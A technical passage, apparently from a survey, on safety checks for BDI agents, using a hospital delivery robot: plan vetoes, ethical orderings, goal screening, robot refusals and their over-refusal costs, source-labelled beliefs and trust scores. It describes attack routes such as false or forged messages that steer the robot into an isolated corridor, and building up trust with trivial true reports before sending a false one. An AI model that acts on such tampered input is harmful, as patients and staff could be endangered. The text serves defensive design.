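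This result does not follow from the published formula. After the local pizza, the shortfalls in health, wealth and sustainability are 53, 40 and 71.5, and their squares add up to 9,521.25. A frozen meal changes the levels by +10, +10, −7 and +15, which leaves shortfalls of 40, 27 and 65 and a total of 6,554, so it should be the clear choice. One of the printed numbers may be wrong, or the solver may have used a different formula. The method could still be sound, but the example is poor evidence that a designer can predict what such an agent will do from the numbers it is given.

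The method has two further problems as a safety check. The constraints require the robot to choose exactly one plan for each goal it pursues, so it cannot reject every available meal. If wealth is the overriding concern, it serves toast, which Cranefield and colleagues describe as highly unhealthy. Also, because of the `max` in the formula, any amount by which a value exceeds its target has no effect on the score. A patient with a health level of 115 could therefore eat the toast without worsening the score. That may be reasonable for diet, but a robot should not be allowed to expose a patient to infection because the patient has been well lately.

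Many people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to put numbers on them. In *Integrating CP-Nets in Reactive BDI Agents*, Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers let the programmer state preferences such as "if I am travelling, I prefer not to reserve anything". A CP-net (conditional preference network) is a set of such preferences, each holding all else being equal. Before the agent runs, a separate program uses them to sort the agent's plans from best to worst and rewrites the agent's code in that order. The agent can then pick the first applicable plan as usual, with no extra deliberation while it runs.

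In their example, a travel assistant would rather not travel at all and, if it has to, would rather not reserve anything. The rewritten program puts driving ahead of flying, because flying involves a reservation. But the assistant's strongest preference, not to travel, has no effect. Both plans for the goal involve travelling and the method only sorts them, so the assistant still travels.

*Declarative Preferences in Reactive BDI Agents*, by Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers, extends this to preferences about results. Its example agent can play a match for fun, to win at any cost, or cautiously to avoid losing. The programmer lists the expected effects of each style of play, such as gaining or losing the support of spectators. A logic solver generated 192 possible runs of the program, and the 36 that were relevant to the choice between the three plans gave six different outcomes for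 each plan. If the agent is first in the ranking and has met none of its other aims, it tries playing for fun first, then to win, then cautiously.

When a plan can turn out in several ways, Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues judge it by its best outcome. They argue that the agent, rather than an opponent, will choose how to carry out the later steps. This is reasonable when the agent is choosing how to enjoy a match, but a safety check needs to consider the worst outcome. Suppose the hospital robot can complete `!unload(drug, room12)` by handing the drug to the patient or by leaving it on an open shelf where a visitor's child could reach it. Judging the delivery plan by its best outcome counts only the handover, though the robot may later use the shelf. Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues concede, however, that examining all conditions and results is intractable in general.

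### Ethical orderings

A weighted sum lets many small benefits pay for one serious harm. One alternative is to put ethical principles in order of seriousness and compare plans by the worst principle each one breaks. Here is an invented policy for the hospital robot, with the most serious principle first:

1. Do not leave a patient without an urgent drug.
2. Do not carry infection between wards.
3. Do not take a nurse away from other patients.

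Plan p2 breaks none of these, p3 breaks the third and p1 breaks the second. The order is therefore p2, p3, p1, regardless of how fast each plan is.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, built an ethical policy into how a BDI agent selects plans. They used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a stated property, to show that the agent carries out the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". An earlier paper by the same group, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, applies the idea to an agent that controls an unmanned aircraft. It shows that the agent behaves unethically only when it has no more ethical option.

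In symbols, such an agent chooses from

$$\mathsf{Best}(A) = \{\,p \in A \mid \text{no } q \in A \text{ is more ethical than } p\,\}$$

If $A$ is non-empty and the policy's ordering has no cycles, this set contains at least one plan from $A$. So an ethical ordering, unlike a veto, cannot reject every plan. If p1 is the only applicable plan, it is also the most ethical one, and the robot can enter the isolated corridor without contradicting the proof.

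The proof also takes the policy and the beliefs as given. If the policy ranks the wrong principle first, or the robot has no information about the isolation, the agent can satisfy the proven property and still do harm.

Other designs put the ethical check in a separate component. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) discusses a "governor" that assesses a system's options and prunes them to leave the most ethical. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues) adds a layer to a robot's control system to moderate its actions. If the governor always leaves the best of the options it was given, it can't reject all of them, so it has the same gap as the ordering.

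### When no plan is permitted

Now suppose the service lift breaks down and Lee goes off duty. Plans p2 and p3 are no longer applicable, so $A = \{p1\}$. The veto removes p1, leaving the permitted set empty.

If a veto removes the robot's only plan for a delivery, a standard interpreter treats the goal as failed, just as if the robot had never had a plan. But a robot with no plan needs a programmer to write one, whereas this robot has a working plan and a reason not to use it. Both would be useful to someone deciding what to do next, so the veto should record which rule removed which plan.

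The simplest response is to stop, so the robot drops the goal and stays out of corridor B. That is probably right for a routine vitamin tablet. But if the drug is adrenaline, stopping may be the most dangerous thing the robot can do, especially if the pharmacy assumes the delivery is on its way. Where the robot stops also matters, since it would be a hazard in a fire exit, and an aircraft cannot simply stop in mid-air.

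Stopping is better thought of as another plan, with its own steps and consequences. For the hospital robot, it might mean moving out of the way, telling the pharmacy that the delivery has failed, and keeping the drug locked up until someone collects it. A programmer has to write this plan in advance, and it has to work when the lift is out of order, since that is one of the times the robot will need it.

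The robot could also ask a person:

```
m3:  +!choose_from([]) : true
       <- !move_aside; !ask(charge_nurse, minutes(2), Answer); !act_on(Answer).
```

The trigger of m3 is an empty list, so the plan responds when m2 has removed everything. A useful question to the charge nurse would include what the drug is, how urgent it is, and the fact that the only remaining route crosses an isolated corridor. The nurse may know something the robot doesn't, such as that the isolation ended an hour ago or that a porter nearby is free. But the nurse may also be busy with another patient, so the plan needs a time limit and a fallback. When the time runs out, the robot must again choose between stopping and p1.

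The remaining option is to take the least bad plan, which the invented policy above can do if the programmer adds stopping to the list of candidates. If the robot is carrying an urgent drug, stopping breaks the first principle and p1 breaks only the second, so the robot goes through the corridor. If it is carrying a vitamin tablet, stopping breaks no principle, so the robot stays where it is. Without stopping on the list, the robot would carry the vitamin tablet through the isolated corridor because p1 would be the only candidate.

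With this flexibility, the hospital can no longer say that the robot never enters an isolated corridor, only that it does so when it believes everything else is worse. That belief may be wrong. If a faulty sensor reports that the lift is broken and an old rota shows no nurse on duty, the robot will take an urgent drug through corridor B while a working lift and an available nurse are both close by. Someone could also get the robot into the corridor by sending it false messages about the alternatives, without tampering with the veto.

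Some choices have no agreed ordering of options to program. For example, an unmanned aircraft about to lose power above a full football stadium might have to either come down on the crowd or climb into the path of a small passenger plane. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that ethical dilemmas may have no agreed solution, and argue that asking the people affected for their values is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct. A programmer still has to decide what the aircraft will do, since doing nothing also has consequences.

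A hospital could reasonably mix these responses. It might ban a few actions outright, such as giving a patient a drug the robot cannot identify, and accept that some deliveries will fail as a result. For the isolated corridor, it might let the robot ask first and go in only if the drug is urgent and nobody answers.

### Side effects that nobody described

Every method so far depends on someone having written down what a plan does. Suppose a programmer adds a fourth delivery plan for when the lift is out of order:

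```
@p4[minutes(4), crosses(corridor_c)]
p4:  +!deliver(Item, Room) : holding(Item)
       <- prop_open(door_7); drive(corridor_c); drive(Room); !unload(Item, Room).
```

Corridor C is open, and the robot is allowed to prop doors open. But door 7 separates corridor C from the isolated corridor B, and when it is open, air from the isolated area flows through it. The robot's program has no beliefs, labels or plans about air.

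The lenient veto keeps p4, because the robot cannot derive that p4 is forbidden. The strict veto also keeps it if the robot believes that corridor C is open. A ν-BDI agent would simulate the plan, but the simulation would change only the facts listed as effects of each action, and the effect listed here is that door 7 is open. Meneguzzi and colleagues state that their agents consider only the intended effects of actions. In the pizza robot's sum, an unlabelled effect counts as zero. An ethical ordering would rate p4 as highly as p2, because p4 breaks no principle given the robot's beliefs.

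In the flood example, the simulation detected the danger in area 2 only because the programmer had listed "the next area becomes unsafe" as an effect of isolating an area. Without that line, the prohibition would never come into force. The three options that fulfil the obligation would then tie at 1 under the same scoring, although two of them evacuate people into area 2.

The problem with door 7 is hard to notice but easy to fix by listing the airflow as an effect of opening the door and adding a norm against it. Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues observe that an agent may not know the effects of its actions in advance, or may be wrong about them. In their paper on the travel assistant, they leave side effects as an open problem and add that combining the side effects of single actions into those of a whole plan is not trivial.

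The strict rule can help if `safe(p)` means that a person has reviewed the whole plan, rather than that the robot has inferred its safety from the parts. Plan p4 would then stay out of use until someone had reviewed it, ideally someone who knows how the ventilation works. A reviewer can also miss the airflow problem, but the plan would not pass merely because the program contains nothing about airflow. The hospital could also put an air-pressure sensor by the door and have a safety shield, a monitor attached to the plan, stop the robot when the pressure changes, although the door would already be open by then.

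## Refusing a goal before adopting it

In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues distinguish a goal's description of the state the agent seeks from its set of plans for reaching that state. A veto on plans affects only the set of plans. If it removes every plan for taking a drug to room 12, the robot stays where it is, but it may still have the goal of delivering the drug.

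What happens to the goal then depends on the language. AgentSpeak allows an agent to drop a whole intention as soon as it cannot take the next step. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, consider this too weak a commitment, because the obstacle may be temporary. In their language, CANPLAN2, a programmer can write a goal as

$$\mathsf{Goal}(\varphi_s,\ !e,\ \varphi_f)$$

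where $\varphi_s$ is the condition for success, $!e$ is the event that triggers plans for the goal, and $\varphi_f$ is the condition for giving up. The agent keeps a top-level goal of this kind until it believes $\varphi_s$ or $\varphi_f$. If no plan can run, it waits and tries again when one can.

This is useful if the delivery is legitimate and corridor B is only closed for the afternoon. But if nobody should be taking that drug to room 12, the veto only postpones the delivery. If the agent searches its plan library again at each attempt, a route that a programmer adds next week for other deliveries could also let the robot make this one.

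A goal may return after the agent drops it. CANPLAN2 lets programmers write rules that create a goal whenever the agent holds a certain belief. For example, an idle cleaning robot that believes a room is dirty adopts the goal of cleaning it. If a metalevel plan drops this goal while the robot still believes the room is dirty, the rule creates it again. The agent therefore needs to record the refusal and check that record before adopting the goal again.

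### Where goals come from

The event `+!deliver(drug, room12)` looks the same whether a pharmacist, a stranger or one of the robot's own plans produced it. To screen goals sensibly, the agent has to record where each one came from, because different origins call for different tests:

| Origin | Example | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Keep the battery charged | Did someone review this goal for situations like the present one? |
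| User | A nurse asks for a blanket | May this person ask for this, and is it permissible? |
| Another agent | The pharmacy's system requests a delivery | Does the sender have authority over this kind of goal? |
| Reaction to an event | The robot detects a spill and decides to mop it up | Is the belief about the event true, and does anyone want this response? |
| Running plan | p1 posts the subgoal of unloading the drug | Does the original request cover this subgoal, and is the subgoal itself permissible? |

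A goal that arises from an event needs particular care because nobody asked for it. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini argues that agents should tell their users when they form new goals. She worries that an agent learning from its surroundings may develop goals its designer never intended.

### A rule that drops unapproved goals

Costantini proposes a rule that applies to any goal the agent has formed through its interaction with the environment. She writes it for DALI, a logic-based agent language, using a temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "never" for stating when something holds:

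```
ALWAYS
  goal(G),
  not designer_specified(G) OR not user_approved(G)
  ÷ drop(G)
```

The part before the `÷` is the condition that the agent monitors, and the part after it is the reaction. Writing $D$ for "designer-specified" and $U$ for "user-approved", the agent should drop a goal $G$ if

$$\neg D(G) \vee \neg U(G)$$

and so keep it only if $D(G) \wedge U(G)$. Failing either test is enough for removal. Costantini's explanation is looser than her formula. She writes that the agent must constantly verify conformity to specification "or however adherence to user approval", which a reader could take to mean that one of the two is enough. The difference matters for the hospital robot:

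| Goal | Designer-specified | User-approved | Both required | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a drug the pharmacist has approved | yes | yes | kept | kept |
| Recharge the battery | yes | no | dropped | kept |
| Fetch a patient's newspaper | no | yes | dropped | kept |
| Send patient records to a visitor's phone | no | no | dropped | dropped |

Requiring both prevents a user from getting the robot to do a task that nobody designed it for, such as disconnecting a ventilator. But it also makes the robot drop the goal of recharging unless a user has approved it in advance. In another of Costantini's examples, a robot sets itself this goal every six hours, so a designer who used both rules would need to give routine goals a standing approval. The robot also drops a goal if the message approving it gets lost.

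The rule as printed contains an error. Costantini defines the reaction as running when the monitored condition fails. With `ALWAYS`, the condition fails for an existing goal exactly when the goal is both designer-specified and user-approved, so an interpreter that followed the rule literally would drop the goals it is supposed to keep. Replacing `ALWAYS` with `NEVER` gives the intended behaviour, and she uses `NEVER` in a similar rule for retrying goals.

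The agent doesn't monitor the condition continuously. It checks at a set frequency, every ten minutes by default, and a goal can come and go in between. If a goal lasts $d$ minutes, begins at a random time and the checks are $k$ minutes apart, the chance that every check misses it is

$$1-\frac{d}{k}\qquad\text{for } d<k.$$

At the default frequency, the check would miss the robot's six-minute delivery by lift 40% of the time and its three-minute delivery through corridor B 70% of the time. Costantini notes the same problem in a rule about keeping enough of a resource in stock, and suggests checking more often or raising the threshold. Only more frequent checks would help here, because approval has no threshold. Even then, dropping the goal would not undo what the robot had already done.

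Each round of checks takes time proportional to the number of rules, so Costantini advises keeping that number low. In her experiments, a DALI program that kept duplicates out of a queue of up to 500 items ran faster than plain Prolog once the queue was large. The experiments did not cover how often checks run or involve dropping goals, so they provide little evidence of how much time the approval rule takes.

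To stop a goal before the agent acts on it, Costantini has a pair of metalevel rules called `solve` and `solve_not`. Whenever the agent attempts a goal or subgoal, the interpreter looks for rules of either kind that apply to it. The attempt can succeed only if `solve` succeeds, where the programmer has defined it, and `solve_not` does not. The periodic rule is then still useful for goals that lose their approval later. (A safety shield can also watch for the adoption of a goal.)

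### Robots that reject instructions

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, built a robot that decides whether to accept a spoken instruction to do X. They list five conditions for accepting it:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do X.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do X.
3. Goal priority and timing: it is able to do X right now.
4. Social role and obligation: its role obliges it to do X for this person.
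5. Normative permissibility: doing X violates no normative principle.

The last two conditions decide whether an instruction becomes a goal:

$$\mathsf{obl}(\alpha,\varphi)\ \wedge\ \neg\mathsf{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathsf{goal}(\alpha,\varphi)$$

Agent $\alpha$ adopts the goal $\varphi$ if it is obliged to achieve $\varphi$ and is not permitted to leave $\varphi$ undone. A supervisor can oblige the robot to pursue ordinary goals, but only an administrator can oblige it to pursue certain others. The robot is permitted to leave a goal undone if the goal is unsafe, that is, if it could harm any agent, including the robot.

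In the demonstration, a small humanoid robot sits down and stands up when a person tells it to. The robot is facing the edge of a surface, and when the person tells it to walk forward, it replies that it cannot because there is no support ahead. The person repeats the command, and the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person then says "I will catch you" and gives the command again, and the robot walks forward.

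The robot refused the command at a different stage each time. When it first heard the command, it had no belief about the edge, so it adopted the goal. The walking script then switched on the sonar, detected the edge and failed, which left the robot with a belief that there was no support ahead. Because of this belief, the robot rejected the repeated command before adopting the goal. The screening rule therefore worked only once the robot had the relevant information, and the first time, the sonar check inside the plan kept it from falling.

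The promise to catch the robot counts as an exception to the rule that walking off an edge may cause harm. None of the published rules checks whether the person can or will keep the promise, so a false promise would have the same effect. In further demonstrations, the robot refused to walk into an obstacle and refused instructions from someone without the right role. Briggs and Scheutz presented all of these demonstrations as proofs of concept and had not yet tested the system more widely.

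An agent's role can be a reason to refuse even a harmless task. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues describe a robot on duty in the common area of a care home. If a resident asks it to come and help in their room, the robot may have to refuse because it would be leaving its post.

### Conflicts with existing goals

A legitimate goal can still conflict with goals the agent has already adopted. Thangarajah, Padgham and Harland (2002), in *Representation and Reasoning for Goals in BDI Agents*, had agents check a simple class of desires for consistency and resolve conflicts using a preference ordering. They found that checking did not add significant overhead.

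Logically consistent goals can still compete for the same resources. In *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008) used a goal-plan tree, which branches from each goal to its plans and from each plan to its subgoals. They added up resource needs from the bottom of the tree to get a best-case and a worst-case total for the goal. The agent adopts a new goal only if it has enough resources for that goal and all the goals it has already adopted.

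Suppose the hospital robot has 50 units of battery charge and its current deliveries may need up to 30. A new delivery needs between 10 and 25, depending on the route. Together, the deliveries could need 55 units, so a robot that must never run out should refuse the new one or restrict it to routes that need at most 20.

Shaw and colleagues tested the idea with 30 goals and five kinds of resource, repeating each setup 50 times. An agent without the check started every goal and wasted resources on ones it could not finish. The agent with the check finished every goal it started and, when resources were low or moderate, achieved 36–96% more goals than the other agent in about the same time.

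These results come from simulated tasks that the researchers modelled by hand. They also proved that the general problem of deciding whether some schedule achieves all the goals without running out of resources is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Checking whether a new goal conflicts with existing ones does not test whether it is legitimate. *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents*, by Leask, Alechina and Logan, presents GROVE, a model in which users and other agents can ask an agent to adopt or drop goals. The agent works out which goals it can achieve together and chooses the combination it prefers. A new high-priority goal can displace an old one, so a stranger's request marked "urgent" could displace the goal of delivering a patient's medication. GROVE has no test of who may make a request. Requests to drop goals need such a test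 as much as requests to adopt them, since a stranger could do as much harm by cancelling a delivery of adrenaline as by ordering one of morphine.

### The same delivery as a subgoal

Suppose the hospital robot stores each request as a belief instead of posting the goal at once. Two metalevel plans then decide what to do with it:

```
authorised(pharmacy, deliver(Item, Room)).
authorised(cleaning_robot, clear(Trolley)).

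m4:  +requested(Goal, Sender) : authorised(Sender, Goal)
       <- !adopt(Goal).

m5:  +requested(Goal, Sender) : not authorised(Sender, Goal)
       <- !refuse(Goal, Sender).
```

A cleaning robot asks for `deliver(morphine, room12)`. It has no authority to order drugs, so m5 refuses. (A message filter could also have rejected the request based on its sender.) Later the cleaning robot asks for `clear(trolley_4)`, which it is allowed to do, and m4 adopts the goal. The hospital robot has this plan for clearing a trolley:

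```
p5:  +!clear(Trolley) : on(Item, Trolley) & label(Item, Room)
       <- pick_up(Item); !deliver(Item, Room); !clear(Trolley).
```

Trolley 4 holds a box of morphine labelled for room 12. The robot picks up the box, and p5 posts `!deliver(morphine, room12)`. This subgoal comes from a running plan, not from a message, so it triggers neither m4 nor m5, and the robot delivers the morphine. The cleaning robot need not have meant any harm. The label may be out of date because the patient has moved.

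Looking through the goal-plan tree before adopting `clear(trolley_4)` would show that the robot may have to deliver something, but not what, unless the robot already had beliefs about the trolley's contents. The designer could instead check each subgoal when the plan posts it, as Costantini's `solve_not` rules do. By then the robot knows that the item is morphine, but it is already holding the box, so it needs a safe way to put the box back or hand it to a nurse.

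The robot also has to determine whose authority counts. If it treats the subgoal as its own request, the delivery passes the check, because delivering drugs is its job. It should instead trace the subgoal back to the cleaning robot. Sardina and Padgham define a structure that could help, a chain of active goals in which the agent pursues each goal for the sake of the one before it.

Requiring the requester to have authority for every subgoal would block a lot of ordinary work. A patient may ask for a glass of water without authority to send a robot into the staff kitchen. A workable rule might let approved plans use the kitchen on anyone's behalf but require separate authority for controlled drugs, wherever they come up in a plan.

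### Harmless goals pursued harmfully

Some goals pass every test and still lead to harm. Briggs and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a robot for one more plank for the floor, and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. The contractor was entitled to ask and the goal itself was harmless, but the robot chose a harmful plan to achieve it.

Briggs and Scheutz's safety rule is based on a goal's effects. This works for walking forward, where the goal and the action are nearly the same, but a robot can get a plank from a shop, a van or a fence. If the robot refused a goal whenever one of the plans for it could do harm, it would have to refuse to get the plank. The hospital robot would likewise have to refuse every delivery, because p1 goes through the isolated corridor. A robot that refused a goal only when all the plans for it were harmful would agree to get the plank, but it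 would need a separate veto to rule out taking it from the fence.

It is better to accept the goal of getting a plank and reject the plan to take one from the fence. The goal check covers who may ask and whether the result is acceptable, while the plan check covers how the robot may achieve it. To reject this plan, the plan check needs the information that the fence belongs to a neighbour. A more careful instruction, such as "get a plank from the van", would also help, but people rarely list everything they don't want a robot to do.

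### The cost of refusing legitimate goals

Illegitimate requests are probably rare in a hospital, so even an accurate test can produce mostly mistaken refusals. Suppose the robot gets 1,000 requests a day, of which 10 are illegitimate. If the test catches all 10 but also refuses 2% of the legitimate requests, it makes about 20 mistaken refusals, which is two out of every three. Staff who notice this may start overriding every refusal, including the correct ones.

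People may give up on tasks that matter when a robot objects. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which people told a robot to knock over towers of soda cans. The robot protested when they chose the red tower, which it had just finished building, and obeyed only after repeated requests. Roughly a third to a half of the participants ended the task before the robot stopped protesting. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so the experiments tested people's reactions rather than a machine's judgment. Still, if people give in this often when little is at stake, a busy nurse might also accept a robot's mistaken refusal.

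How a robot words its refusal also matters. In another experiment, 58 people watched videos of a robot refusing either to give a hint in a board game or to look for money in someone's wallet. The robot refused with either a mild question or a rebuke. People liked it clearly less when it rebuked someone for wanting a hint. There was weaker evidence that they found the mild question too soft a response to the wallet request. Briggs and colleagues suggest using the milder wording when the robot is unsure.

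A refusal does less damage if the person who made the request can correct it. If the hospital robot refuses to deliver adrenaline because the substitute nurse asking for it is not on its list, it should give that reason and immediately ask someone with authority to approve the delivery. If the substitute asked for a newspaper, the robot could reasonably accept the substitute's word.

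## Checking a belief's source before accepting it

The vetoes and goal checks described so far all depend on the robot's beliefs, so one false belief can make several of them fail. Anyone who can change what the robot believes about corridor B can send it there without modifying its plans or rules.

### Reports and beliefs

In their 1985 report, Georgeff and Lansky separate what a sensor reports from what the system believes. In their example, sensor s-101 observes that an object A is being held. If the system adds `(holding A)` to its database, it treats the statement as true. If it adds `(believes s-101 (holding A))`, it records only the sensor's report, which it can compare with reports from other sensors before adding `(holding A)`.

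Georgeff and Lansky wanted this distinction because they did not assume that sensors were accurate, but their system could not yet handle statements of the form `(believes s-101 ...)`. They expected that defining and implementing such statements would take further research, especially with several processes running at once.

They were also cautious about the system's own actions. A device that performs an action must either assert that it achieved the goal or call a test to check. An assertion is weaker evidence than a test. For example, a gripper that reports success whenever it closes will do so even when it closes on nothing.

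### Source labels

In AgentSpeak, the source label on a belief serves a similar purpose. The label can be `percept`, the name of another agent, or `self`, for something the agent noted while running a plan. The examples here shorten Jason's `source(nurse_station)` to `nurse_station`. A belief can have several labels. If the robot also sees the warning sign on the door, its belief becomes `isolated(corridor_b)[nurse_station, percept]`.

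A plan can demand particular sources. Vieira and colleagues define when a statement $a_1$ with the set of labels $S_1$ follows from the beliefs $bs$:

$$bs \models a_1[S_1] \iff \text{there is } a_2[S_2] \in bs \text{ with } a_1\theta = a_2 \text{ and } S_1 \subseteq S_2$$

The statement must match a stored belief that has every label the plan requires. In one example, a plan requires that the agent itself saw a drowning person, written `drowning(Person)[percept]`. The belief `drowning(man)[percept, passerby]` satisfies this. A plan that requires two witnesses to cheating, `cheating(Person)[witness1, witness2]`, does not apply if only `witness1` has reported it.

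The empty set is a subset of every set, so a condition without a label accepts any source. An AgentSpeak plan therefore treats every stored report as true unless the programmer remembers to ask for a source. This is the opposite of the default in the s-101 example, where the system would have to take a further step before it treated a report as true.

Requiring a particular source can also make a plan miss useful information. Vieira and colleagues describe a helicopter robot that sees a fire spreading and tells a commander robot on the ground. The commander then sends a firefighter to that side of the building. Its plan has the unlabelled trigger `+spreading(D)`. If the trigger were `+spreading(D)[percept]`, the plan would respond only to fire that the commander saw for itself, and the helicopter's reports would not trigger it.

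### How a message becomes a belief

Under the rules of Vieira and colleagues, the interpreter picks a message from the inbox using a function that can give some messages priority. If it is a "tell" message and the social acceptance function, SocAcc, accepts it, the interpreter updates the agent's beliefs and events. For each statement $b$ from a sender $id$, the update is

$$bs' = bs + b[id], \qquad E' = E \cup \{\langle +b[id], \top\rangle\}$$

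where $E$ is the set of events and $\top$ marks an event that came from outside the agent's own plans. If the message answers an earlier question, the interpreter also resumes the intention that was waiting for the answer.

An agent can withdraw a statement with an "untell" message. The interpreter then removes that sender's label from the belief and deletes the belief if no labels are left. An agent can therefore withdraw only its own statements. If another robot sends an untell message about `isolated(corridor_b)`, the belief remains because it still has the nurse station's label.

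Jason uses plans for this message handling, and its release notes for version 2.0 describe a setting for choosing the file that contains these plans. A programmer could therefore use metalevel plans to screen incoming beliefs instead of doing all the screening in SocAcc.

### A false report about corridor B

Suppose the hospital's systems announce the end of an isolation with a `lifted` message. The programmer adds an exception to the robot's veto:

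```
forbidden(P) :- crosses(P, Place) & isolated(Place) & not lifted(Place).
```

Another robot on the network, agent7, now tells the hospital robot `lifted(corridor_b)`, which is false. Without a source check, SocAcc accepts the message and the interpreter stores `lifted(corridor_b)[agent7]`. At the next delivery, the condition `not lifted(corridor_b)` fails, so the robot can no longer derive that p1 is forbidden. Because p1 comes first in the program, the robot drives into the isolated corridor.

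The programmer can prevent this in SocAcc by refusing `lifted` messages from every sender except the nurse station. The interpreter then deletes agent7's message. The alternative is to accept the message and have the veto ask for a source:

```
forbidden(P) :- crosses(P, Place) & isolated(Place)
                & not lifted(Place)[nurse_station].
```

The stored belief has only the label `agent7`, so p1 stays forbidden and the robot takes the lift.

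Both versions keep the robot out of the corridor, but if it stores the report it can also follow it up:

```
m6:  +lifted(Place) : not lifted(Place)[nurse_station]
       <- .send(nurse_station, askIf, lifted(Place)).
```

If the nurse station confirms the belief, the belief gets a second label and the robot can use p1. If not, the station replies with an untell message. Under the published rules, an agent sends this reply whenever the statement does not follow from its beliefs, so the reply could mean either that the corridor is still isolated or that the station has no information about it.

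SocAcc also has to accept the nurse station's reply. The rule for refused messages deletes the message without resuming the intention waiting for it, so a filter that refused the reply could leave m6 waiting indefinitely.

### An honest mistake

Suppose a nurse ends the isolation of corridor D but clicks on corridor B by accident. The nurse station sends the robot `lifted(corridor_b)`. The message has the right label, so it passes the checks in both SocAcc and the veto, and the robot enters corridor B, which is still isolated.

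A source check can fail in several ways that need different remedies:

| Question | What could go wrong | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Who is named as the sender? | The robot has lost the label | Keep the label with the belief |
| Did that sender really send it? | An intruder uses the nurse station's name | A digital signature |
| Is the sender reliable on this matter? | agent7 has no information about infections | A list of approved senders, or a trust score |
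| Is the statement true? | A nurse clicks on the wrong corridor | Independent evidence, such as the sign on the door |

AgentSpeak's labels name a belief's source, but the message system must ensure that the name is genuine, because Vieira and colleagues' rule for exchanging messages simply attaches the real sender's name. An intruder who could forge the nurse station's name would get its label and all the privileges attached to it.

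The programmer can guard against honest mistakes by requiring two sources, for example `lifted(Place)[nurse_station, percept]`. Suppose each source wrongly reports an isolation as lifted 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 0.04% of the time. But if the second source is agent7, and agent7 just repeats what the nurse station told it, both are still wrong 2% of the time.

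Vieira and colleagues leave out nested labels, which could record that agent7 heard the statement from the nurse station. Without them, the robot would see two names and treat them as two independent sources.

Georgeff and Lansky reproduce some of NASA's procedures for the space shuttle, which contain a warning of this kind. When the crew suspects a leak, it compares the helium pressure on a display with the pressure on a meter. If they disagree, the crew must treat this as an instrument failure and must not use a certain other display to check the meter. The procedure gives no reason, but presumably the same fault could affect both that display and the meter.

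### Trust scores

A list of approved senders classifies each sender as reliable or unreliable, while a trust model gives each one a score that can change with experience. Vieira and colleagues mention that other researchers have developed elaborate accounts of trust, and they suggest that plans could apply these by checking source labels. They do not choose or test one.

Here is a simple model. Let $n$ be the number of reports from sender $s$ on matter $m$ that the robot was later able to check, and let $c$ be the number that turned out to be correct. The score is

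$$\mathsf{trust}(s,m) = \frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

A new sender's score starts at 0.5 and moves towards its actual record as reports accumulate. Suppose agent7 cleans floors and has been right about 38 of 40 spills. Its score for spills is 39/42, or about 0.93. If it has reported on isolations twice and been right once, its score for isolations is 0.5. A robot that requires 0.9 would believe agent7 about a wet floor but not about corridor B. If agent7 had a single score for all matters, it would be about 0.91, and the robot would accept the false report about corridor B.

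A new sender with a perfect record needs eight correct reports to reach a score of 0.9. This is slow for an honest newcomer, yet an attacker can get there quickly by sending eight true but unimportant reports, and then send a false one. Keeping a separate score for each matter makes this harder, because the attacker has to be right about isolations first.

The robot also needs a way to find out afterwards whether a report was true. If it can find out only by acting on reports, and it never acts on reports from senders who score below 0.9, new senders stay at 0.5 forever. The robot also can't tell from a sender's high score which report is wrong. With 98 correct reports out of 98, the nurse station would score 0.99, and the robot would still accept its mistaken report about corridor B.

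### Checking messages against each other

An agent can also compare a new message with earlier ones. *Argus*, by Christie, Singh and Chopra, replaces Jason's message handling with protocols. A protocol specifies which messages agents may exchange, who sends each one to whom, and what information it contains. Some of this information is a key that identifies what the message is about, like a case number. A program called an adapter checks each message before the agent's plans respond to it.

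Their running example is an exam. A professor sends each question with a test number and a question number, which together form the key. If a student's agent then receives a different question with the same two numbers, its adapter rejects the message. In simplified notation, a new message with key $k$ and contents $q$ is consistent with the stored messages $L$ if

$$m(r) = q(r) \quad \text{for every } m \in L \text{ with key } k \text{ and every item } r \text{ in both } m \text{ and } q$$

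The adapter also checks outgoing messages. An agent can send a message only if it already has the information the message depends on. Christie and colleagues also model a clinic ordering a laboratory test, where the laboratory can send results only if it has a record of the order and the specimen.

These checks do not test whether a message is true. In the exam, a student, Galahad, answers that his favourite colour is blue, but the professor's solution is yellow. The answer passes the checks because it contradicts no earlier message. The teaching assistant's plan then compares it with the solution and gives it no marks. No one in the exam is dishonest, so the example does not show how well the checks would work against a sender who lies.

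A consistency check can also block the correction of a mistake. Suppose the nurse station announces under case number 17 that the state of corridor B is "lifted", notices the error, and tries to send "isolated" under the same number. The nurse station's own adapter would block the correction, because an adapter does not let its agent announce a second value for the same item and key. Even if the correction were sent, the robot's adapter would reject it for contradicting the earlier message. The designer of the protocol therefore has to provide a separate message for corrections.

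Christie and colleagues say that the check on incoming messages is redundant if the protocol is safe and the agents are trustworthy, but that they include it as good practice. In their formal rules, each pair of agents has its own channel, so the receiver always knows who sent a message. But the implementation uses UDP, an internet protocol that does not verify the sender's address, so a hospital would need to add its own authentication.

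Argus has no SocAcc function. Christie and colleagues object that SocAcc puts decisions outside the agent's beliefs and plans, where neither the agent nor other programmers can inspect them. They call leaving a received message out of an agent's beliefs "an exercise in self-deception". In their design, the adapter stores each valid message with the names of its sender and receiver, and keeps these records apart from the agent's other beliefs. The agent then uses its plans to decide what to do about each message.

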